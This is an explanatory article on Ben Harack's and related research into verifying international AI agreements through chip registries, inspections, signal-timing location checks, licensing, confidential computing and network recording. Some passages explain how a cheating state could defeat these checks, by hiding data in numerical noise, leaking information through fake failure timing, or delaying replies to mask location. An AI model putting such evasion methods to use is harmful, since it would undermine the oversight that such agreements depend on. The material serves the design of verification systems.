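# Ben Harack on verifying AI agreements through chips and data centres

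## Harack's work and what a verifier of an AI agreement must establish

In international relations, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Much of arms control has depended on it. Before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, specialists spent years developing equipment to show that missiles leaving a Soviet plant complied with its terms, without revealing too much else. Researchers now ask whether states could check an agreement on artificial intelligence in a similar way, for example a cap on the size of new models or a ban on training them with data about biological weapons.

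Ben Harack, a doctoral researcher in international relations at Oxford, thinks AI agreements could be verified, provided that verification begins with the hardware. According to the Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Harack*, he wrote his master's thesis on the physics of semiconductors and spent a decade in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and manager. He changed fields because he had come to expect powerful AI to be very hard to control, and thought that unchecked pursuit of it could upend the global order and perhaps even set off a nuclear war. He is now affiliated with the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group.

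His early work in the field dealt with civilian AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than firms. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They set aside military AI as a slower and harder problem.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, examines how states might check each other's AI in both commercial and secret facilities. The report has 27 authors, some of them from institutes for arms control and non-proliferation, and they state at the outset that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. They drew on existing literature and informal conversations across disciplines, and did not build hardware or run experiments.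 In April 2026, Harack restated the argument for general readers under his own name in *AI Verification*, an article for the online publication Lawfare.

### What the Verifier needs to know

Harack and his co-authors call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover. The Verifier is the other state, or the international body, that judges the evidence. Two rival states bound by the same rules would each be both Prover and Verifier. The authors assume that the Prover wants to demonstrate compliance but also looks for ways around the checks, and that it will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

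Game theory explains why states should want verification. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation can survive if the two play repeatedly, but each must be able to see when the other has cheated and punish it. The more likely they are to meet again, the more a cheat stands to lose in later rounds. Harack and colleagues add that quick detection also discourages cheating, because punishment follows sooner. History gives some support to this reasoning. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved its verification problem, which took decades. They accepted a Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If AI has the strategic value that many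 governments suspect, the chemical case is the better guide to AI agreements.

What the Verifier must find out depends on whether the rules cover training, fine-tuning or inference. Training creates a model from a large body of data, fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour in more detail, and inference is the use of the finished model. A rule on training might limit the total computation or forbid certain data, and similar rules could apply to fine-tuning. A rule on inference might allow a data centre to run only models that had complied with the training rules, or let only particular users ask some kinds of question. Inference has become more important since developers began to build "reasoning" models, which use more computation on each answer, so an agreement that covered only training would now miss more than it once did.

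### Why the scheme starts from the chips

Developers make AI out of data, algorithms and compute, which here means the specialised chips on which AI runs and the calculating capacity they supply. Data and algorithms are information. A state can show a dataset to a Verifier, but it can hardly show that no copy exists elsewhere, and controlling an algorithm would mean controlling the people who know it. Chips, however, are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, house and power, and a Verifier can count them.

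Few companies can make the best chips. When Harack and colleagues wrote, the Dutch firm ASML was the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominated their fabrication. States along that supply chain could therefore track the hardware from its origin. Harack and colleagues contrast this with cyber weapons, which someone in any country might write on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment. They estimate that training even a moderately significant AI system cost at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

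The argument is much stronger for big training runs than for modifying and running models after they are trained. Once a developer has published a large model, others can make small changes to it and run it on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. The most powerful gaming processors are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to include them, limit their use for AI, or accept that they are not covered.

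### What outsiders can see for themselves

States already watch one another without asking permission, and that has been enough to verify some treaties. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because nobody thought a country could hide a fleet. According to Harack and colleagues, every agreement on nuclear weapons before the INF Treaty relied on unilateral means such as satellites.

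Outside observers can learn much less about a data centre. An analyst can estimate its size from satellite images, and other sources may indicate roughly what hardware it contains. But the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and run a permitted one the next, and the building looks the same on both days. Electricity use can help to expose a data centre that a state has failed to declare, but it reveals very little about the calculations inside.

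Spies and hackers may learn more, but no state can count on their success, since security practices change and two rivals are unlikely to see equally well into each other's systems. A government that catches a violation may also keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose the source. Harack and his co-authors therefore give unilateral methods a supporting role, chiefly catching false or incomplete declarations. To check what was computed, the Verifier needs the Prover's help.

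### Secrets, and proving that something is not happening

That help carries a risk, because information that demonstrates compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses. The paper calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. It gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. An AI agreement would raise similar fears. A list of every chip's location would be very useful to a Verifier, but also to an attacker if some of the chips belonged to an army.

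The tradeoff is more severe the more sensitive the information is and the more a method reveals beyond the point at issue. It is less severe when the other side's intelligence services already know the information, since a state loses nothing by disclosing it then. A check that revealed only whether a state was complying might involve no tradeoff, and much of the technical scheme is designed to get close to that.

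The other difficulty is logical. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that no hidden team is training a prohibited model, it would have to rule out every place where such a team might be working. Harack and colleagues can reduce this asymmetry but not remove it. The Prover declares its sites and equipment, which gives the Verifier definite claims to test, while intelligence services look for omissions. The finite number of chips also limits what a state can hide. If a state owns a million AI chips and can show what 950,000 of them did all year, anything it is hiding must have run on the remaining 50,000, plus any chips that nobody else knows about.

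The scheme is weakest on that last group, which is why chip registries and inspections matter so much to it. Harack and his co-authors offer only a partial answer to secret production. Money and skilled people that a country puts into its known chip factories are not available for hidden ones, so a verifier can roughly estimate how large the hidden share could be.

### Three tools from cryptography

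Harack hopes to ease the tradeoff with techniques that let one party prove something about data without handing the data over. The simplest is the cryptographic commitment. Suppose a state holds a file of training data, *x*. In March it runs the file through a public hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short string, and gives the Verifier the result, *c* = *H*(*x*). In September it lets the Verifier inspect the file. The Verifier computes the hash again, and if the result equals *c*, the file is the one from March, because changing even a comma would have changed the hash. Until September the Verifier holds only *c*, and it cannot reconstruct the file from *c* if the hash function is sound.

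A Prover can commit to a very large number of records and let the Verifier choose a few to open. This works well against large-scale cheating. If one record in a hundred breaks the rules, a random draw of 300 will include at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only one in a million does, the same draw will almost certainly include none.

A commitment fixes a file's content but doesn't establish its history, so a dishonest state could commit to a harmless file that its chips had never touched. To tie data to a machine, the Verifier needs a root of trust, which is a secret key built into the hardware. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that a message came from a particular chip, as long as the key has never left that chip. Someone who had copied the key could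 imitate the chip on another computer.

Remote attestation uses such a key to report, over a network, what hardware a device is and what code it runs. Suppose a Verifier in Vienna has reviewed and approved a program. A distant server hashes the program it has loaded, signs the hash with its built-in key and sends it to the Verifier. If the hash matches that of the approved program, the Verifier knows that the server has loaded that program unaltered. The Verifier doesn't need to know where the server is, which matters to an army that wants to keep the location secret. The method depends on the key being secure, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge serious open questions about how well the keys in current chips would withstand attack.

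### Four pessimistic assumptions

The scheme rests on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, meant to keep it from failing at the next technical surprise. It should still work if one of them proves too pessimistic.

They assume that developers can spread the training of a large model over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Google had already trained a Gemini model across more than one data centre. A Verifier who watched only the largest sites would miss a run that a state had divided into a thousand small jobs. The scheme therefore has to cover small data centres as well, and it must show whether jobs at different places and times belong to the same model. If training had to happen in one place, a huge new data centre would suggest that a huge new model was being trained, but under this assumption the Verifier can't rely on that clue.

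Harack and his co-authors assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so the same number of chips could produce far more capable AI than before. A limit set in terms of computation could therefore be out of date soon after an agreement is signed. The agreement would need a way to revise its thresholds quickly, and the verification methods would have to work for smaller models, of which there are many more.

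The remaining two assumptions concern secrecy. One is that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, so a scheme fit only for commercial data centres would leave out the users whom rivals fear most. The other is that future treaties may apply detailed rules even to that work. The Verifier would then have to establish exactly what a secret computation did without learning the secret. This is by far the hardest of the four demands, and it accounts for most of the design's complexity, including a neutral data centre for the final checks.

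The report is optimistic in places, including in its expectation that specialised chips will remain well ahead of other hardware for AI. It states that none of its optimistic predictions will come true without political will. If specialised chips lost their lead or political will were lacking, the four cautious assumptions would not be enough to make the scheme work.

### Which agreements states could verify

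With these assumptions in place, Harack and colleagues judged examples from five families of agreement, dividing regulation into data centres and weapons.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
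| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits on sharing depend mainly on trust in the recipient. A state that sends chips or knowledge abroad must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them, and better technology reduces that risk only slightly.

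The "no" for data centres in 2025 is based on the most sensitive uses. Harack and his co-authors allow that near-term methods might work for civilian AI, and in 2026 Harack wrote that existing tools are probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on them to keep state secrets from a country with the cyber capabilities of the United States or China.

Weapons remain hard to verify even after five years because they move and because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy build countermeasures. An inspector might confirm that a drone carries an approved model, but its owner could install another the next day. Harack and colleagues considered limiting what the AI can control, limiting the computing power on board, proving which model a device contains, and keeping logs for later review. Each option either reveals too much to be readily acceptable or depends on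 technology that does not yet exist.

All these verdicts are the report's judgements, made without testing a verification system, and "limited" and "maybe" don't correspond to measured detection rates. The timing is also approximate. The table allows five years, but elsewhere the report suggests that a crash programme for a few key data centres might take about one year, and wider coverage one to three years of intense work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published sixteen months after the report, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing before the two countries could settle on practical arrangements.

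## Accounting for the chips and inspecting the data centre

Before a Verifier can check what a country's chips computed, it has to know which chips the country has, and either where they are or who is responsible for them. Some of the tools for this are decades old and come from nuclear arms control, while others exist only as proposals.

### Which chips to cover

Negotiators first have to decide what hardware the agreement covers. The narrowest option is to cover only the newest AI chips, of which a few million existed when Harack and colleagues wrote. A wider agreement would add older AI chips, and the widest would also add the vast number of consumer graphics cards in gaming consoles and home computers. States could begin with the newest chips and widen the scope later, since those chips matter most to AI and only fairly recent chips have the confidential computing features that some later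 checks may need. However, much AI work would go unchecked at first.

Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, and ask how much the other 20 per cent should worry a rival. They give no general answer, because it depends on what the agreement is for. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a state has a million equally good AI chips, 200,000 of them outside the system. If the agreement forbids training runs that need 100,000 chips for three months, the state could secretly complete two of them in that time. If it forbids only runs that need 500,000 chips for three months, the hidden chips could do the same work in seven and a half months, so the system would delay a violation but not prevent it. The 20 per cent would matter far less if it consisted of gaming cards scattered across millions of homes.

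### Registering chips and following them

A chip registry lists every covered chip with a unique identifier and its current owner. Without identifiers, inspectors couldn't tell chips of the same model apart, so a state could show them the same thousand chips at two sites. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have a built-in key that can serve as the identifier.

A registry that chips update over the internet almost certainly needs such keys. If inspectors update it on occasional visits, a much cruder method may be enough. An inspector can stick glitter to a chip's casing, photograph the pattern and compare the photograph with the chip on the next visit. The flakes fall at random, so a forger would struggle to reproduce the pattern.

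Neither method finds a chip that nobody registered. To find one, states would have to follow chips from the factory to the data centre and record each transfer. They would also have to track the machines that make advanced chips, especially extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, to know of every plant that could produce them. Harack and colleagues deliberately leave most of this to other work because researchers have already studied the chip supply chain heavily. That is reasonable, but the registry will miss any chips that this tracking misses.

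Recent evidence about that tracking is discouraging. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the US Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a supply chain with many intermediaries, saying the chips were diverted "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

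A chip still in its box can't respond to a message over the internet, so a registry needs someone who is allowed to open the box. Nvidia had this problem when it tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. According to Huang in AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look in all of them. Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

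Knowing a chip's location also doesn't establish who uses it. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A registry of chip owners and locations would not reveal that use.

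To look for undeclared sites, the Verifier could also compare a state's list of data centres with the large loads on its power grid. Because governments guard detailed maps of their grids, Harack and colleagues suggest that each side submit its data to a protected computation that reveals only whether the two datasets match. This could still reveal too much, because a Verifier might choose questions whose answers expose the grid's layout, and a Prover might learn from the questions how much the other side's intelligence services know.

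### Checking where a chip is

An owner may declare one location and send the chip to another. To check, the Verifier can time a reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its built-in key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

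*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two allows for the return journey. A reply after 2 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 300 km away. Light is about a third slower in glass, so if the signal went through optical fibre the limit is about 200 km.

Detours and busy networks lengthen the delay, so the method can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer without copying its key to a computer close to the server. The method still only places the chip somewhere within a circle around the server. A circle with a 200 km radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so a quick reply to a server there would rule out China but would not identify the country.

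Some commercial software can already locate chips roughly. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A tool for customers is unlikely, by itself, to catch a customer who smuggles chips.

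A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The options include facility inspections, company attestations, and pings, in which a chip signals its location when it comes online. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The timing method rests on simple physics, but nobody has shown how well it would work on millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

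The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's inspections are merely "periodic", so an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move the chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

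At the start of December 2026 the bill was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Scott first signalled support for such measures on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

If it passes, the act will help one government enforce its own export rules, but it won't provide verification that rivals would both trust. It applies to chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, so it would give China no information about data centres in the United States. China would also have little reason to trust a location feature that an American company built to satisfy American law and that might have other functions. Two rivals would need rules that bind them both and equipment that both have examined. Harack and colleagues mention a light version in which each state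 takes responsibility for all the chips within its borders and continuously shows the others that it is doing so. They consider this technically simple but politically difficult, and leave it to future research.

### Inspecting the building

Once a state has declared a data centre, inspectors could visit it to confirm that the building matches its plans and contains the declared hardware, connected as declared. They would return when the operator replaced equipment, when the Verifier demanded a visit (a "challenge inspection" in arms control), or at random.

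Harack and colleagues think such visits would expose few secrets. An inspector walking through a data centre would see the racks, cables and room layout they came to check, but not what the chips are calculating. Inspectors have worked in far more sensitive places, such as missile plants. The visits would reveal more if the building also held military equipment, so the report advises governments to keep such equipment separate now, before any agreement exists.

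The larger problem is the number of chips. Harack and his co-authors cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023. Inspectors could not check every chip frequently, so after the first full check they would have to rely on samples.

How well this works depends on how many chips a cheat needs to alter. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the operator has altered 1 per cent of them. As with the sampled records described earlier, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If a single altered chip is enough to cheat, the chance of finding it with the same sample is 300 in 100,000, or 0.3 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to check 95,000 chips.

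The second case is a real possibility, because one modified part inside a group of connected chips might give an outsider access to the whole group's data. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished hardware can't guard against that. The calculation also assumes that the inspector can recognise an altered chip, but no known method can detect changes deep inside an advanced chip without destroying it.

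### Watching it between visits

Between inspections, the Verifier would rely on seals and tamper-evident casings to show whether anyone has opened the equipment, and on video and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers to detect people moving or modifying it. Harack and colleagues write that such monitoring, done correctly, would not affect the Prover's security. This is optimistic, since they acknowledge elsewhere that very detailed readings of a chip's power use can reveal the data it is processing. They propose using only aggregated readings and analysing even those under the same protections as other secrets.

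The Verifier can also monitor the hardware by sending each device a fresh challenge every few seconds, which the device signs with its key. The report calls this a liveness ping. If an operator disconnected a device to modify it, the device would miss a ping. But AI chips often break down, so a missed ping proves little by itself. If a chip stops answering, the Verifier could check whether its power use and network traffic stopped at the same moment, as they would if it had really failed. Each kind of sensor could have its own key, so a cheat would have to defeat several independent systems at once.

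Repairs are a weak point because they give the operator a legitimate reason to open the equipment. An inspector could attend each repair, but nobody has worked out how much this would slow down a large data centre. Harack and colleagues ask for research on this. They also want researchers to collect general techniques for inspecting data-centre hardware and to develop continuous monitoring good enough to make on-site tampering infeasible.

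### Licences to run

A licensing scheme goes beyond observation by letting hardware run at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, a signed digital permission that expires after a set time. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way. The scheme could apply to single chips or to pods, groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. To renew a licence, the hardware would have to answer a fresh challenge with its own key, so that its owner could not stockpile licences. A late request could prompt an inspection.

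How easily a state can leave the agreement depends on who issues the licences. If the Prover runs the system and the Verifier only sees every licence, the Prover can leave with all its chips working. If the Verifier runs it, a departing state may lose the use of its hardware, at least until its engineers find a way around the lock. That risk makes promises more credible, but most governments would need a great deal of persuading to accept a system that lets a rival switch off their AI during a quarrel. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, where each side accepts being vulnerable because the other is too.

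States could instead divide the power to issue licences among several parties. If all of them must consent, each has a veto, and an attacker who destroyed one party's key would block all future licences. Requiring only three keys out of five, for example, would avoid this, but the other parties could then outvote a state on licences for its own chips.

### Chips that armies want to hide

Militaries have a strong objection to most of this, because location checks that help customs officers would also help missile planners. Less precise location data would reduce that risk somewhat. A state could also take public responsibility for a chip without saying where it is.

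Harack and colleagues develop this second idea into a proposal for data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would bring the hardware to a joint facility, inspect it, install sensors and seal the container. The army could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending signed evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were following the rules. This evidence would travel through a network that the army controlled and could use to hide where the evidence came from. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection. Delaying the container's replies would help hide it from the timing method described above. A reply held back until 100 milliseconds had passed shows only that the container is within 15,000 km, which covers most of the planet.

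The proposal has obvious weaknesses. Sensor data might indirectly reveal a container's location, although shielding and less precise sensors would reduce the danger. Repairing a chip would require returning its container to the joint facility, so armies would need spare capacity. Armies might also refuse to supply detailed records of what the chips did, however well those records were protected. In that case, Harack and colleagues suggest, states could agree to run only finished models in the containers and to develop new ones at large, known sites. A state that broke the agreement would put its development sites at risk of attack, but its rivals could not be sure of destroying its mobile chips in a first strike.

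Harack and colleagues call the container proposal highly speculative and list it among their research priorities. Engineers would have to find out whether a sealed container can provide enough evidence about its contents without revealing its location, and how long it can run before something inside needs repair.

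## Recording what the chips compute

Once inspectors have confirmed which chips a data centre contains, the Verifier still needs a record of what those chips have done, one that the Prover can keep secret but cannot rewrite. Harack and colleagues' ideal is "verifiable confidential computing", which would let a state hide its computations from everyone else and later prove exactly and completely what it did. They know of no system that achieves this, but they describe two ways to approximate it, one using security features inside the AI chip and the other using recording devices in the network. In both, the Prover keeps the data and the Verifier gets only cryptographic commitments to it.

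### Recording on the chip

Confidential computing hides a program and its data from everyone but their owner, even from whoever operates the machine. It builds on remote attestation, so it can also show an outsider which program ran.

Suppose a state wants to fine-tune a model under an agreement that forbids training on data about biological weapons. Specialists from both sides read the training program and approve it. The chip attests that it has loaded this program, then generates commitments to the starting model, the training data and any code that the Prover wants to hide, such as a secret algorithm. At the end of the run, it generates a commitment to the finished model. The Verifier now holds a few short strings that connect the approved program with one set of inputs and one output, so the Prover can't later pass off a more harmless dataset as the one it used.

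Companies developed confidential computing for commercial customers, who typically rent chips and want to keep their data from the firm that owns them. Under an AI agreement, the owner of the chips is a state that may want to falsify the record and can assign its best engineers to the task. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also stresses how little protection such hardware offers against capable attackers. Researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing. The scheme therefore needs the seals, sensors and inspections that make it hard to tamper with a chip unnoticed, as well as the chip's own attestations.

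### Recording on the network

Network recording needs no special features in the AI chips. Both sides inspect a device and install it on a cable. Whenever data passes, the device saves a full copy for the Prover, hashes the data and sends the hash to the Verifier. The Verifier can rely on the hashes because it has inspected the device and can see how and when the device produces them. Months later, the Prover can open any part of the log for checking.

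If the chips encrypt their traffic, the Prover must reveal the encryption key along with the log. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest creating a separate key for each job, so that the permanent key inside the chip can stay secret.

The chips that work together in a pod may exchange far too much data for the Prover to put such a device on every connection in the building. The recorders would have to be nearly as advanced as the chips' own connections, and hardware that advanced is very hard to inspect. Harack and colleagues would instead record only what enters and leaves the pod, perhaps at a single gateway machine.

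Much less data crosses that boundary, at least when the pod is answering users. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that each chip in a busy data centre generates 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and that each token adds about 200 bytes of traffic. At those rates, a 72-chip Nvidia rack would send out about 29 megabytes a second, less than 1 per cent of the capacity of a typical link at the edge of a data centre.

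The drawback is that nobody records what happens inside the pod, so the Verifier has to work out from the inputs and outputs whether the pod did the declared job and nothing else. Harack and colleagues leave open how large a pod could be before that became impractical. They also suggest running chip and network recording at the same time. The two depend on different secret keys, so a cheat would have to defeat both.

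### Why the record needs a perimeter

A recorder on a cable misses data that travels by any other route. A chip's attestation may be accurate for one job without showing whether the chip did other work that day. For the record to be complete, the Verifier has to know that no data entered or left unnoticed, which is the purpose of a digital perimeter. Inspectors would have to confirm that everything inside can communicate only through the monitored connections. They would also have to stop anyone from bringing in a transmitter later, which becomes harder as electronics shrink, and Harack and colleagues consider even the possibility of small drones.

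Harack and colleagues describe four forms of perimeter. With an air gap, the data centre has no remote connection, and couriers deliver encrypted files and, separately, the keys to open them. This is the simplest form to describe, but blocking every radio signal and sound is difficult, and they are unsure how a Verifier could reliably check a facility that sends nothing out. An air-gapped site also couldn't serve users over the internet.

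Network verification lets data through but records it all, at the edges of the building and of each pod. A smuggled file would leave traces in at least two places, so a cheater would need to defeat at least two devices with separate keys.

Enforced encryption instead uses gateway hardware to encrypt all outgoing data with two keys, one from each side, so neither side can read the files alone and a stolen copy is useless. The Verifier can withhold its key until the checks are finished, which gives the Prover a strong reason to cooperate if it has spent a fortune training the model. But a chatbot's answers have to reach its users in readable form, so this method suits training better than everyday use.

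Combining network verification with enforced encryption gives the Verifier a record of all traffic and protects any file that someone manages to copy. This looks like the strongest of the four for training, but when a model serves the public, the Verifier has to rely mainly on network verification.

Even a perfect record of the traffic doesn't reveal everything it means. The Prover could hide a message in the last digits of numbers that look like noise. Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much could escape this way through a language model's answers. Tiny rounding differences mean that two runs of the same model may not match exactly, so a checker has to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheat can use that tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips at 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak would be

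0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. If the computations were exactly repeatable, the checker would not need to tolerate any mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published software that makes a leading model repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

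Smaller leaks would be harder to stop. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the timing of when answers break off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 1,000 bits a day, roughly a short text message. That is far too little to smuggle out a model, but it might be enough for the result of a hidden calculation.

Harack and colleagues also exclude computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could send and receive hidden data through those tools. They call the resulting problems "potentially unresolvable". This is a large gap, since AI agents now do much of their work by browsing websites and using other software.

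### Inside the chip or around it

Confidential computing is already on the market, but a manufacturer would have to design any new recording feature, and the new chips would then take years to replace the old ones. However, an on-chip mechanism operates where the computation happens, and criminals with few resources would struggle to tamper with it. It can also enforce rules directly, for example through licences.

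The harder problem is trusting the chips. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. An engineer might photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it away and photograph the next. It isn't clear that this would work for a whole chip, and it would destroy the chip. There is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that took apart a dozen clean chips could still install a thirteenth with a back door. Rivals could instead supervise the manufacturing together, but TSMC, Nvidia and their governments would fiercely resist exposing trade secrets.

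Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices could avoid much of this. Unlike a competitive AI chip, a device that records traffic doesn't need the newest manufacturing methods, so engineers could build it from older, simpler chips, which inspectors can image or rivals could produce together. Designing, building and installing it might take as little as several months of focused work, though that estimate is probably for a first device rather than a national system. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of network recording at scale, and simpler chips might slow the network down.

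Older chips may not solve the trust problem either. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. This adds no circuitry and is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. A recorder on an optical cable also needs a complex processor to turn light into bits. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they failed.

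One way around this is to do without a device that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues asked whether two or more independently designed recorders could make the same commitments, with only the Prover's machine keeping the data. Cankaya and colleagues worked out a similar design for a gateway that would carry all of a data centre's outside traffic. The Verifier computes the hashes on its own processor. A passive optical splitter on the cable that carries them out diverts part of the light to the Prover, who can confirm that the hashes are correct and that nothing else is leaving. The splitter is a piece of glass, so it has no software that could hide a back door.

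The gateway also removes places where the Prover could hide a message. It releases data on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between packets carry no information. It replaces arbitrary numbers in the packets' address labels with random ones. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result alone.

### Purpose-built hardware: flexHEG

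James Petrie and Onni Aarne, one of Harack's co-authors, propose a more ambitious mechanism called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as an on-device processor that makes verifiable claims about the AI chip's past and future behaviour. Aarne and Petrie think its most distinctive advantages are in international governance. Within one country, a regulator might rely on cloud companies to monitor how customers use their chips, but rival states may have no intermediary they all trust with that access.

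*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the design into a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, for instance by counting the operations in a training run. The enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. Outsiders could audit the design because it would be open source, and the parties could change the rules later if enough of them approved.

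In Harack's scheme, the Verifier mostly checks a record after the work is done. A flexHEG could check the work as it happens and block whatever breaks the rules. The enclosure only needs to reveal tampering if the aim is to prove what a chip has done. Guaranteeing what the chip will do requires an enclosure that permanently disables it when someone tries to break in, because otherwise a state could remove the device and keep using the chip.

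Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Building it into new chips would be the most secure option, but they estimate that such chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, the new chips would have displaced the older ones between 2029 and 2033. Adding the system to existing chips would be quicker, perhaps by replacing the part that connects the chip to the network, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. Harack and colleagues borrow the idea of putting a trusted enclosure around an untrusted chip and apply it to pods and whole data centres.

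### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) was published in the same month as Harack's report and is an overview based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Miles Brundage contributed to both. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
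|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of the chips' own activity | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems; a separate trusted cluster for analysis |
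| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for third parties to confirm |

Harack and colleagues rely mainly on the first two layers and give people a supporting role, since a state can staff a secret project with loyalists. Baker and colleagues share that doubt but think a whistleblower programme could be set up quickly, because it needs no new technology. They consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which are easier to detect than the small, scattered and secret computations that Harack's pessimistic assumptions include.

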